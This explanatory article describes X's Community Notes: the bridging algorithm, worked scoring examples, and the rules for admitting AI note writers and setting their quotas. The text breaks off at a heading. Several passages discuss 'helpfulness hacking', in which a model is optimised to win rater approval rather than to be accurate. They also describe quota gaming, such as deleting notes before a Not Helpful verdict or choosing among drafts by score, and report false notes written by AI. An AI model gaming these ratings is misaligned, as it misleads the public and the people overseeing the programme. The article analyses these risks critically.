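# AI-written Community Notes on X and the human ratings that decide which are shown

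## What are Community Notes, and what changed when X let AI write them?

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X (Twitter until 2023) that lets users attach short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading. Volunteers write the notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes the public sees. According to X's help page, the notes do not represent the company's viewpoint, its teams cannot edit them, and a post with a note stays up unless it breaks X's rules. The company publishes the algorithm's code and the rating data, so outsiders can check much of what it claims.

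Since September 2025, some of the notes have been written by automated accounts that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2026, a single AI writer operated by X itself produced 52% of the notes shown to the public, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the team that runs the programme.

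### Contributors, ratings and the status of a note

Anyone who enrols as a contributor may rate notes, but must earn the right to write them. The rule dates from 2022, when Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* announced a score called Rating Impact. Contributors start at zero and may write notes once they reach five. Social Media Today explained that the score reflects how often a contributor's ratings helped identify notes that later earned a verdict from the wider group. Writers whose notes raters repeatedly reject lose points and may temporarily lose the right to write. The 2022 rules also required a verified phone number, six months on the platform and no recent violations. Newcomers qualify by anticipating what other contributors will conclude, without being tested against an outside record of the facts.

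A rater marks a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and may add tags giving a reason, such as "Incorrect information". A bridging algorithm then favours notes approved by raters who have usually disagreed with one another, so one political camp should not be able to get its favourite notes shown just by having more raters.

Every note begins with the status Needs More Ratings, when only contributors can see and rate it. If raters of differing views approve of the note, it gains Helpful status and appears under the post for everyone. If they reject it, it gets Not Helpful status and stays hidden. X's papers call these statuses "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH), "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH) and "Needs More Ratings" (NMR). Miller and colleagues report that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful.

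About 87% of notes never reach a verdict, according to Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an October 2026 essay by Renée DiResta, who researches online rumours and now runs her own AI writer. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of June 2026, distinguishes two kinds of undecided note. Some have hardly any raters. Others have dozens, perhaps with a majority in favour, but their support comes mostly from one side of the political spectrum. The algorithm holds these notes back without rejecting them, since raters from the other side may still support them.

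Success rates can mislead because they depend heavily on whether they include the many notes still waiting for a verdict. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 8.9% of all human-written notes reached Helpful status, according to R Street Institute's figures. Among only the human-written notes that were rated Helpful or Not Helpful, the share was 68.5%.

A note without a status can also reach the public, because contributors can copy notes that the algorithm hasn't selected for display under a post. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that wrongly disputed the origin of a video from the October 2025 "No Kings" protest. Users shared a screenshot of the note before raters had finished evaluating it, and used it to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation.

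### From Birdwatch to a model for other platforms

Twitter announced the programme as Birdwatch on 25 January 2021. Keith Coleman, the vice president who introduced it and still oversees it, hoped it would "respond quickly when misleading information spreads" (The Washington Times, 2021). The pilot had about 1,000 selected users, all in the United States (Dwoskin, 2021, *Twitter's Birdwatch pilot is an experiment in using crowdsourcing to police misinformation*). Their notes appeared only on a separate Birdwatch site.

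In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it renamed the programme Community Notes and began showing highly rated notes directly under posts. Musk also laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking. Contributors from other countries joined in stages over 2023 and 2024.

Other companies then adopted the idea. YouTube began testing notes on videos, TikTok introduced a similar feature called Footnotes, and Meta brought notes to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under Meta's *Community Notes* rules, as on X, contributors, not the company, decide which notes appear, and the author of a post cannot remove one. Meta has gone furthest in replacing professional fact-checking with notes. It ended its arrangement with outside fact-checkers in the United States in 2025, and in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, according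 to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Meta's own Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has said that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checkers.

### Too late and too few

The simpler of critics' two complaints about the programme is that it is slow. A volunteer has to notice a post, look into it and write a note, and then enough other volunteers have to rate it. R Street Institute's *Social media platforms have incentives to get the truth right* reports delays of up to 15 hours under the purely human process. The institute's later study found that human notes took a median of 6.3 hours to reach a first verdict, excluding notes that never reached one. Delay limits a note's effect because the note can only influence people who haven't yet seen the post. Miller and colleagues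 cite research by Slaughter and others in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached.

The other complaint is that most misleading posts never get a note. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked at posts on X that made false claims about the coming US midterm elections. The Straits Times reported that NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the claims were uncorrected and only 13 posts carried a note.

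AI writers had been at work for more than a year by then, so a shortage of people willing to write cannot be the whole explanation. DiResta's experience suggests that many notes are written but fail to win approval. When a false story that the Texas politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution went viral, writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it. DiResta's received five ratings, and when she checked, about 2% of the notes had reached Helpful status. A post can therefore lack a note because nobody wrote one or because the proposed notes didn't gather approval from both sides. AI writers can directly help with the first problem, but they do little for the second and may worsen it if more notes compete for the same raters.

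### How AI writers came in

Li, De and colleagues (2025) made the case for letting AI write notes in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, published in June 2025. The nine authors, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argued that LLMs already showed promise at researching claims, reconciling sources and drafting neutral summaries, and that software could do this work faster and for far more posts. They expected humans to keep an edge on breaking news, on niche subjects, and in judging how readers are likely to understand a post. Their proposal depends on the view that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, not who drafted it, so AI could write notes without making the programme less legitimate as long as humans did all the rating. This view is plausible, but the paper argues for it without testing it.

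On 1 July 2025 X announced the AI Note Writer API, which lets outside software fetch posts and propose notes. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) recorded the slogan as "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge". Developers could use Grok, X's own model, or any other. Their AI writers started in a test mode and needed approval before contributors would see their notes. Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* reported that X would accept the first writers later in July, but Miller and colleagues date the first admission to 2 September 2025. R Street Institute counted only 93 AI notes in all of September.

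Nathan Young, who built the bot behind the first AI note to win raters' approval, described how it worked in *World's First AI Community Note*, writing as nathanpmyoung. When enough contributors had requested a note on a post, the bot passed the post to Perplexity, an AI search service, which looked for relevant articles and summarised them with citations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the note, then opened the link in the draft to check that the page supported the text, because LLMs often invent web addresses. Further filters removed drafts that answered sarcasm or corrected nothing significant.

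Young's instructions to the model show the style a note requires. One of his examples concerns rumours that President Trump had died. The bad version calls the rumours false, while the good one reads, "Trump was seen golfing on August 29, 2025, according to Reuters." The good version states only what the linked source supports and leaves readers to draw the conclusion. The bot's notes received more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

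On 5 February 2026, X added a different system called Collaborative Notes, in which a contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes in their own words (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). At first, only contributors with at least ten Helpful notes could request one, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), scoring begins once a draft has five ratings. Grok readily replaces a draft rated Not Helpful, but replaces one rated Helpful only when a very high standard is met. Each new version counts as a separate note, and the status locks after two weeks without changes.

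### What AI may do, and what it may not

AI may propose notes, but only humans may rate them. Notes from AI writers, including X's own, enter the same pool as notes from people, and the same algorithm scores them all.

Miller and colleagues write that purple text on the rating form and on the note's detail page labels each note from the API as AI-generated, so raters know which notes come from a machine. This is good for transparency, but it means that a rating may reflect someone's opinion of AI as well as their opinion of the note.

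AI and human notes are scored the same way but written under different conditions. Humans can write a note as soon as a post appears. When Li and Bakker ran an AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones, which gave them more time to collect ratings. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, while humans can also write notes saying that a post is accurate.

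Software also does much of the work before the rating. It drafts the notes, and an automated evaluator trained on contributors' past judgments screens those by new AI writers. Engadget observed at the launch that, despite the talk of humans being in charge, the ratings seemed to be the only point at which a human looked at an AI note. Developers can add their own checks (DiResta approves each of her bot's notes before it goes out), but the system relies on the ratings rather than on these checks.

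The ratings might not track truth even when nobody is trying to game them. Raters might approve a false note in good faith, or leave a true one in the queue. DiResta has often seen the second happen. Her bot's notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, do well, but a note that cites studies on the safety of COVID vaccines meets a hostile reception, even when it is accurate and neutrally worded.

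A note might earn high ratings without being true, a danger that Li and colleagues called "helpfulness hacking" in their original proposal. If developers optimise a model for high helpfulness scores, it may learn to write notes that sound neutral and look well sourced whether or not they are correct, and a capable model could assemble respectable-looking evidence for nearly any claim. Organised raters might also get inaccurate notes shown by rating them helpful.

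A reassuring answer on the first point would not settle the second. Suppose an audit found that almost every Helpful note from before 2025 was accurate. That would show that approval and accuracy went together when notes were written by people, few of whom had any systematic knowledge of what raters reward. The same may not hold for an AI writer that has learned from thousands of past ratings.

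## How does the algorithm turn ratings into a decision?

At first, a Birdwatch note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, and outside researchers pointed out that an organised group could push a note over that threshold. In the paper *Birdwatch*, the programme's own team (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) replaced this rule with a statistical model that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to people of one outlook. X has added a good deal since then, but this model is still central to the scoring.

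The algorithm uses matrix factorisation. The ratings form a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note, where each filled cell holds either 1 for helpful or 0 for not helpful. Almost all the cells are empty. In Birdwatch's first 45 weeks, half of the notes had four ratings or fewer. Matrix factorisation finds a few numbers for each rater and each note that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) recounts that the method became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how viewers would rate films. Film services use estimates of each viewer's taste to recommend films, while Community Notes estimates raters' tastes so that it can subtract their effect from the ratings.

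### The model

The model predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

*predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)*

The global mean is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) nicknames the "General Mood". The model fits it along with its other parameters, under a penalty that pulls it towards zero, rather than taking a plain average of the ratings.

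The rater intercept measures how lenient a rater is. Someone who marks almost everything helpful has a high intercept, so a "helpful" rating from them is weak evidence that the note is helpful.

The note intercept, or helpfulness score, is the approval left over after accounting for the other terms. The decision to show a note depends mainly on this score. Researchers also use it to compare notes more finely than the three statuses allow, as De and colleagues do in their study of Collaborative Notes.

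The last term accounts for viewpoint. It is the product of two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, each of which can be positive or negative. The product raises the predicted rating when the factors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The model estimates the factors from patterns of agreement, without data on how anyone votes in elections, so two people who keep approving and rejecting the same notes end up with similar factors. Which viewpoint gets which sign is arbitrary, since reversing every sign would leave the predictions unchanged.

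In practice the axis is largely political. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with data on political ideology in 13 countries, and they describe the algorithm as inferring a latent ideological dimension. A rater's factor is a position on a continuous scale rather than a party affiliation, and a rater with a factor near zero doesn't clearly belong to either side.

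The model uses only one such scale. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one and expected to add more as the programme grew. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the official code still uses one. If raters also split along another line, such as country or attitude to a particular celebrity, the model has no second scale to account for it.

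The software fits the model by minimizing the total squared error plus a penalty on every number that moves away from zero. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is lighter on the factors, which represent viewpoint, the model uses them to explain as much as it can before it raises the intercept of a note whose approval comes mostly from one side. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

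### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the global mean is 0.17, all rater intercepts are 0, and raters fall into two camps with factors of +1 and −1. This example leaves out the penalties for now to keep things simple.

Suppose 80 raters from the +1 camp rate Note A helpful and 20 raters from the −1 camp rate it not helpful. Note B also has 80% approval, but its average rating is 0.8 in each camp.

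| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the +1 camp | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the −1 camp | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Raw approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept (helpfulness score) | 0.33 | 0.63 |

For Note A, the model should predict 1 for the +1 camp and 0 for the −1 camp. An intercept of 0.33 and a factor of 0.5 give exactly these values: 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0. For Note B, the average rating was the same in both camps, so the factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63. With an intercept threshold of 0.40, Note B would appear on X and Note A would not.

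The size of each camp makes no difference here. If 800 people from the +1 camp had approved of Note A instead of 80, its raw approval would have risen to almost 98%, but the same two numbers would still fit perfectly and the score would still be 0.33. In practice, bridging means that more approval from the same camp doesn't raise the score, because the model already predicts that approval.

A note also doesn't need a majority on both sides. With the example's figures, the intercept is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.17. If every rater in one camp approved of a note and only 20% of the other camp did, the midpoint would be 0.6 and the intercept 0.43, just above the threshold. According to X's help page, a note will appear if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful, but "enough" can be well under half of one camp if the other camp is enthusiastic.

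### Why a few ratings aren't enough

The penalties pull every score towards zero, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. They matter most when there is little evidence to outweigh them. This guards against luck, which could more easily explain five good ratings than fifty.

Multiplying a note's score by n/(n + 5), where n is the number of ratings, gives a rough idea of how having few ratings lowers the score. (The 5 is illustrative, not from X's code, and the real effect also depends on who the raters are.) Note B's score of 0.63 becomes 0.32 with 5 ratings, 0.42 with 10 and 0.57 with 50. It crosses 0.40 at the ninth rating, even though opinion of the note hasn't changed. The note with one enthusiastic camp and one mostly hostile camp, which has a score of 0.43 before this adjustment, would need 67 ratings to reach 0.40.

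This fits Miller and colleagues' report that a note needs about ten ratings in practice to reach Helpful status. They also found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision in June 2026 had fewer than ten. With so few ratings, even a note that both camps liked would probably still be waiting.

### Whose ratings count

The algorithm doesn't use every rating. In the 2022 version, it left out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five, then fitted the model and gave each remaining note a provisional status. It then kept only the raters whose early ratings matched the provisional status at least 66% of the time. A rating counted as early if it was among a note's first five and came within the note's first 48 hours, before there was a published status to copy.

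Raters who also wrote notes had to meet two further requirements once their notes had enough ratings. They needed at least five times as many provisionally Helpful notes as Not Helpful ones, and an average score of at least 0.05 across all their notes. Together, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The algorithm then refitted the model to the remaining ratings and used the new scores for the final decision. Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the scoring system for *COMMUNITYNOTES*, a study of what makes notes helpful, and showed that X still fits the model, filters the raters and fits it again.

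The filter judges raters by whether their ratings agree with the algorithm's first-round results. This removes people who rate carelessly or at random, but when the first-round result for a note is wrong, it also penalizes raters who judged the note correctly and favors those who made the same mistake.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the core model assumes every rater responds equally strongly to a note's quality. Among raters who pass the filter, someone who opens the source and reads it therefore counts the same as someone who glances at the first line.

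### From score to status

A note needs a score of at least 0.40 for Helpful status, a threshold that hasn't changed since 2022. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a very one-sided note can't qualify on its score alone. Note A would fail both tests. A note must also argue that the post is misleading, because X doesn't display notes that defend a post as accurate.

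A note that attracts an unusual number of certain critical tags must clear a higher threshold than the usual 0.40. In its guide to the ranking system, X (2025) describes a separate rule for the tag "Incorrect". For each rater and note, the system estimates how likely that rater was to use the tag. If many of the people who used it were unlikely to, the note faces a higher threshold, and a strong enough signal blocks it from Helpful status. This is sensible because an "Incorrect" tag from a note's natural supporters is more informative than one from its opponents.

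A note with Helpful status keeps it until its score falls 0.01 below the threshold, which for an ordinary note means below 0.39. Without this margin, a note near the threshold could appear and disappear with every new rating.

The rule for Not Helpful status has changed more. In 2022 the cut-off was a score of −0.08, which some research still uses, including *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Under the newer rule, as given by Xing and colleagues, a note becomes Not Helpful if its score falls below −0.05 minus 0.8 times the absolute value of its factor. The cut-off is therefore −0.05 for a note with a factor of 0 and −0.45 for a note with a factor of 0.5. A note is very unlikely to score as low as −0.45 when one side likes it, so the rule mostly rejects notes that both sides dislike, and notes that divide raters stay in Needs More Ratings.

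The system can also reject a note in two other ways. In the first, it adds imaginary ratings to the note and refits the model to see how far a few more ratings could move the note's score. If even the highest resulting score is below −0.04, the note is marked Not Helpful. The second, which X added on 28 February 2025, uses the ratings directly. It rejects a note when at least three raters on each side of the factor scale have rated it, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is no higher than 0.3.

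The worked example shows why X might have wanted this last rule. If one camp's average is 0.35 and the other's is 0.2, few people on either side like the note. But the midpoint is 0.275, so the score is about 0.1, well above the cut-off for rejection. The newer rule rejects the note, while the score rule alone would keep it in the queue and take up more raters' time.

X locks a note's status after two weeks. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that this saves computing time because the system doesn't have to keep rescoring old notes. Locking also means that a mistake not corrected within 14 days is likely to remain, even if better evidence comes out later.

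These rules come from X's guide as of March 2025 and from an account Xing and colleagues published later that year. X revises them often. Its change log has four entries between 28 February and 18 March 2025, and according to a submission to the Oversight Board (2025), X began piloting another new scoring method that November, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

### What X has added since 2022

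The original paper describes one model, but X now runs several versions with the same basic mathematics on different parts of the data and combines their results into one status for each note. The Core model covers countries where the programme is well established, and the Expansion model covers places it has reached more recently. Topic models cover only notes on particular subjects. Software assigns posts to these subjects by searching for certain words, then uses a classifier to find related posts that don't contain them.

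Separate topic models make sense because people who disagree about one subject may agree about another. A single factor learned from all subjects can miss this, but a topic model can learn a separate factor for its subject. Topic models have fewer ratings, so X runs them without the filter on raters. Someone whose record excludes them from the Core model's final round can therefore still influence a note through a topic model. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) attributes 89.4% of published notes to the core algorithm and three major variants, so a study that reproduces only the Core model will get some note statuses wrong.

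X has also added models for more specific purposes. One measures whether raters agree that a note is harassment or abuse, and its results affect the scores that determine whose ratings count. Another scores what X calls "diligence". Other software detects groups of raters who behave almost identically, since their ratings may not be independent, though this may not be enough to stop organised manipulation. Finally, a note must have two tags that explain why raters found it helpful. Otherwise it goes back to Needs More Ratings, however high its score.

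Early scores are unstable because the first people to rate a note may not be typical of later raters, and some notes appeared on X only briefly before returning to Needs More Ratings. On 3 March 2025, X introduced a minimum wait of 30 minutes before it shows any note that meets the standard for Helpful status. Contributors can preview the note and add ratings during the wait.

A note may have to wait longer if a separate model predicts that it will lose its status. The model uses the number of people from each side who have rated the note, the tags they chose, whether the ratings came in a burst, and the ratings on other notes on the same post. It can delay a note for up to 180 minutes but can't reject it. According to X's guide, the final decision always comes from matrix factorisation.

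Because of this caution, the model may delay up to 60% of the notes that go on to keep Helpful status, compared with 25% before the March change. X accepts these delays so that fewer bad notes appear briefly and then disappear.

Checking these decisions from the public code and data takes a lot of computing power. Xing and colleagues used a machine with 64 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De and colleagues ran only the first phase of the algorithm on the full dataset, partly to keep the running time under 24 hours.

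### What the score measures

The helpfulness score measures approval that raters' viewpoints and leniency don't explain. The core model calculates it entirely from who approved of which notes, without using the notes' text, their sources or any record of the facts. The "Incorrect" tag comes closest to a test of accuracy, but it records a rater's belief that a note is wrong, and the filter based on it uses patterns in those beliefs.

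Wojcik and colleagues wanted the algorithm to find notes that were "objectively informative", and they tested this with survey experiments on Twitter users outside the programme. Some saw a misleading post alone and others saw it with a note, which counted as informative if it made people less likely to agree with the post's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by matrix factorisation reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Democrats and Republicans also found the new method's notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about three and ten percentage points respectively.

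The 41% figure is probably a little too high. The team used that survey, which covered only 38 notes, to choose among eight algorithms, and the best performer in such a comparison has usually benefited from some luck. A second survey in April 2022 tested the chosen algorithm on 46 new notes and found a 26% reduction. Some of those notes had scores slightly too low for display, which may also have weakened the effect. The selected notes still appealed more to Democrats, nearly 80% of whom found them helpful, than to Republicans, only about half of whom did.

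These results are good evidence that the method chooses notes that people accept and that change their minds, but less direct evidence that the notes are accurate. A note counted as informative if it reduced agreement with the post, which worked here because the posts in the survey were misleading. By the same measure, a convincing but false note on a true post would also count as informative.

The score can be a good guide to accuracy if accuracy is the main thing that raters on both sides respond to (the evidence comes later). But people of all political views also tend to like clear writing, a calm tone and a source they recognise, and they can share a misconception. If 80% of the raters in each camp believed the same false claim, a note repeating it would score 0.63, the same as Note B.

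## What must an AI writer do to publish notes?

Almost anyone can build an AI writer, but X limits what it can publish. X first tests the writer's drafts and later tracks how people rate its notes. In June 2026, R Street Institute noted that X hadn't published its criteria for admitting these accounts. That September, Miller and colleagues described the rules as they stood in June.

### Signing up and submitting a note

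A developer must accept X's terms and link the writer to an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The account can't already belong to a Community Notes contributor. X forbids developers from using its content to train a foundation or frontier model, but otherwise they can build the writer as they like. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), X can't see how they build it.

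The AI Note Writer API lets a writer fetch candidate posts, have a draft scored, submit or delete a note, and follow its status and ratings. X's developer guide limits a note to 280 characters and requires a source link. Each link counts as one character, according to the instructions Young gave his bot, which probably explains how the median AI note in R Street Institute's data could exceed the limit, at 363 characters. An account can submit only one note per post.

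The writer also has to choose tags that explain what is wrong with the post, such as "factual error" or "missing important context". The writer itself also answers a yes-or-no question about whether the note's sources are trustworthy.

### The 50 test notes

Notes written in test mode collect no ratings. To admit a new writer, X looks at the 50 it submitted most recently.

At least 95% of an AI writer's notes must have working links, so up to two in a batch of 50 can fail. A link works if the web server returns a success code after any redirects. This test catches invented web addresses but not links to irrelevant pages.

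At least 98% of the notes must also pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, so only one can fail. X trained this classifier on human-written notes and the tags that raters gave those notes.

The remaining check uses the ClaimOpinion model, which predicts whether raters are likely to find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. X made it by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict the tags and statuses of past notes. Admission depends on how the test notes' scores compare with those of notes that reached Helpful status:

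- At least 30% of the test notes must score above the bottom 20% of Helpful notes.
- No more than 30% of the test notes may score below the bottom 5% of Helpful notes.

These conditions are lenient. By definition, about 80% of Helpful notes score above the higher mark and about 5% score below the lower one. A new writer could pass with 15 notes above the higher mark, 15 below the lower mark and 20 in between.

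Developers can score a note with the same model before submitting it. According to X's *Evaluate Community Notes*, they send the text of the note and the ID of the post and get back a single score. The model doesn't open the note's link or search for evidence, so it can't detect a wrong date in a calm, relevant note.

X allows 90 requests every 15 minutes, according to its documentation, which is enough for a developer to score several versions of a note and submit the one that scores highest. X's own AI writer does this. Choosing drafts by score favours wording similar to what raters have liked before, and it improves accuracy only to the extent that raters have favoured accurate notes.

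### How many writers get through

Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that began the admission process. Thirteen never submitted the required 50 notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and 15 passed but never published a note for contributors to rate. Of the 32 that did, 19 were still active.

Of the 52 accounts that submitted enough test notes, 47 (90%) passed. The paper doesn't mention any account that failed because of links or abuse. Most of the accounts that dropped out either didn't finish the test or earned the right to publish but didn't use it. These figures count accounts rather than developers, and X runs several accounts for its own writer, so there are probably fewer than 19 independent operators.

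### Hit rate and the daily quota

Once X has admitted a writer, the number of notes it may submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

*hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all counted notes*

X calculates this over the last 14 days. It leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people saw.

Suppose a writer has 200 counted notes, of which 30 are Helpful, 6 are Not Helpful and 164 are undecided. Its hit rate is (30 − 6) ÷ 200, or 12%. If it had also written 300 notes that hardly anyone rated, they would not count, and its hit rate would still be 12% rather than 4.8%.

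The quota rises faster as the hit rate improves:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Each extra percentage point raises the daily limit by seven notes between 5% and 10%, and by 60 notes between 15% and 20%. Miller and colleagues give the maximum as 500 notes a day, while X's online documentation still lists 250. That page describes the API as a pilot test and is probably out of date.

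The full algorithm is more forgiving than the basic formula in some ways. It also calculates a hit rate over the writer's latest 100 notes and uses whichever rate is higher. If both rates are below 5%, good results on the latest 20 notes can still raise the quota. An established writer normally keeps a quota of at least five notes a day, however low its hit rate.

Other rules stop a writer from flooding the system. A writer that has submitted fewer than 20 notes in total may submit up to ten notes a day. An established writer's daily quota can't exceed five times its average daily output over the last 30 days, so a writer with a 12% hit rate that has averaged 15 notes a day gets a quota of 75 rather than 110.

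The strictest limits apply to writers whose recent verdicts are mostly Not Helpful. If at least three of a writer's last five verdicts were Not Helpful, it may submit only five notes a day. If at least eight of the last ten were, it may submit only two. These limits override the hit rate, so a writer with a quota of 500 can drop to five as soon as it gets a third Not Helpful verdict in five. Undecided notes don't count, so a few rejections can restrict a writer with hundreds of notes still awaiting a verdict.

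Deleting a note removes it from raters' view, but the note still uses up quota and counts in the total for the hit rate. Deletion can nevertheless raise a writer's quota. If the writer in the example had deleted its six failing notes before they received Not Helpful status, its hit rate would have been 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, and its quota would have been 200 notes a day instead of 110.

To do this well, a writer needs to see ratings as they arrive. X provides them only to writers whose Helpful notes have outnumbered their Not Helpful notes by at least 100 over the last 90 days. The data includes the tags and groups the ratings by whether the rater's factor is positive, neutral or negative. A writer who qualifies can therefore see how each side is responding to a note before its status is decided.

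Most human writers would get very small quotas under these rules. Among human notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% were Not Helpful, a net rate of about 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could write only five notes a day, the minimum quota. X gives human contributors "top writer" status, with privileges such as seeing which posts users want notes on, if they have a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones. Only 3.5% of the humans who wrote notes in June 2026 met that standard. An AI writer with a 4% hit rate could write only 12 notes a day.

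These comparisons show how selective a high-volume AI writer has to be, but they don't show that its notes are better than human ones, because a human can write about any post, including one the two sides are unlikely ever to agree on, and has no similar quota to protect.

### Where the posts come from

AI writers find posts through four feeds, which X fills according to signs that users want a note. The clearest sign is an explicit request, but X also counts indirect signs, such as a user replying "@grok is this true?" to ask X's chatbot about a post. X also considers what happened after each requester's earlier requests.

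| Feed | Minimum sign of demand | Posts per day | Median age of post | Share of posts with human-written Helpful notes that the feed included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

A post enters the XXL feed first and moves into the smaller ones as demand builds. The Small feed therefore has the highest concentration of posts that will eventually get a Helpful note, but posts reach it late.

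Every admitted writer can use the Small feed. To use the other feeds, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, have a hit rate of at least 5%, and have had no more than 10% of its notes rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires a lead of 100 Helpful notes over 90 days, the same lead required for access to live ratings. A writer with the average human record could use only the Small feed because its hit rate would be too low.

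The main benefit of the XXL feed is speed. The median post arrives nearly six hours sooner than in the XL feed, and a tenth of posts arrive within nine minutes of publication. The XXL feed has almost four times as many posts as the XL feed but covers only about three percentage points more of the posts on which humans wrote Helpful notes, so a writer has to search many unsuitable posts for the few worth a note. In June 2026, AI writers other than X's own wrote 64% of their notes on posts from the Small feed and 31% on posts from the Large feed.

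People who aren't contributors can request notes. Under the 2024 pilot rules in X's *Request a Note*, any account with a verified phone number could make five requests a day. The allowance rose if requests led to Helpful notes and fell if people didn't think the posts needed a note. Human top writers saw an alert once a post had five requests or one for every 25,000 views, whichever was higher, so a post with a million views needed 40. The XL feed now shows AI writers a post after a single request.

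Relying on requests directs AI writers towards posts that are already popular. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) examined 1.1 million notes and requests from June 2024 to May 2025. Requests went disproportionately to posts with many views, high engagement and influential authors, while human-written notes were spread more widely across languages and topics. This bias is useful if the aim is to correct what most people see, but even the XXL feed missed about 27% of the posts on which humans wrote Helpful notes.

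### No check of the facts

The admission checks test whether a note's link works, whether its language is abusive, and whether it resembles notes that raters have approved. None of them compares the note's claims with evidence, so a false note can pass them all if it is polite, relevant and linked to a real page.

Admitted AI writers have proposed false notes. The "No Kings" note, which claimed that MSNBC's video dated from 2017, came from Zesty Walnut Grackle, an AI writer that was one of the programme's top contributors, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Another AI note said an event in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended, apparently failing to account for his second term. Raters kept both notes from being shown publicly. X may have changed its admission tests since then, but the current ones wouldn't necessarily catch either mistake.

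Some developers, like Young, add factual checks of their own. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a bot that cites only links returned by a search and discards any draft in which the language model has written a link itself. It also writes no note when the evidence doesn't directly address the post's claim. X doesn't require any of these checks, and they increase a writer's quota only if they lead to notes that raters approve.

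The quota discourages false notes if raters recognise and reject them, but accurate notes that divide raters also lower the hit rate, because they stay undecided and add to the total. Suppose a writer publishes 100 accurate notes on disputed political claims, each with at least ten ratings. If four become Helpful and the rest stay undecided, its hit rate is 4%, which allows 12 notes a day from the Small feed. A writer that publishes only uncontroversial corrections, with 20 out of 100 rated Helpful and none rejected, may submit up to 500 a day once it has built up its output.

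A developer who wants a bot's notes to be widely seen therefore has good reason to predict what raters will approve and to avoid subjects that divide them. Mahadevan has done the opposite by limiting his bot to US politics, and he expects it to have a low helpfulness rating. The bot was still in test mode.

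## How does X's own AI writer learn from ratings?

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, is subject to the same quota as other AI writers, so it too has to predict what raters will approve. Ratings affect nearly every stage of its work, from choosing posts to withdrawing notes. Li and colleagues proposed training AI writers on ratings in 2025 and called this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

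### Training a writer on predicted ratings

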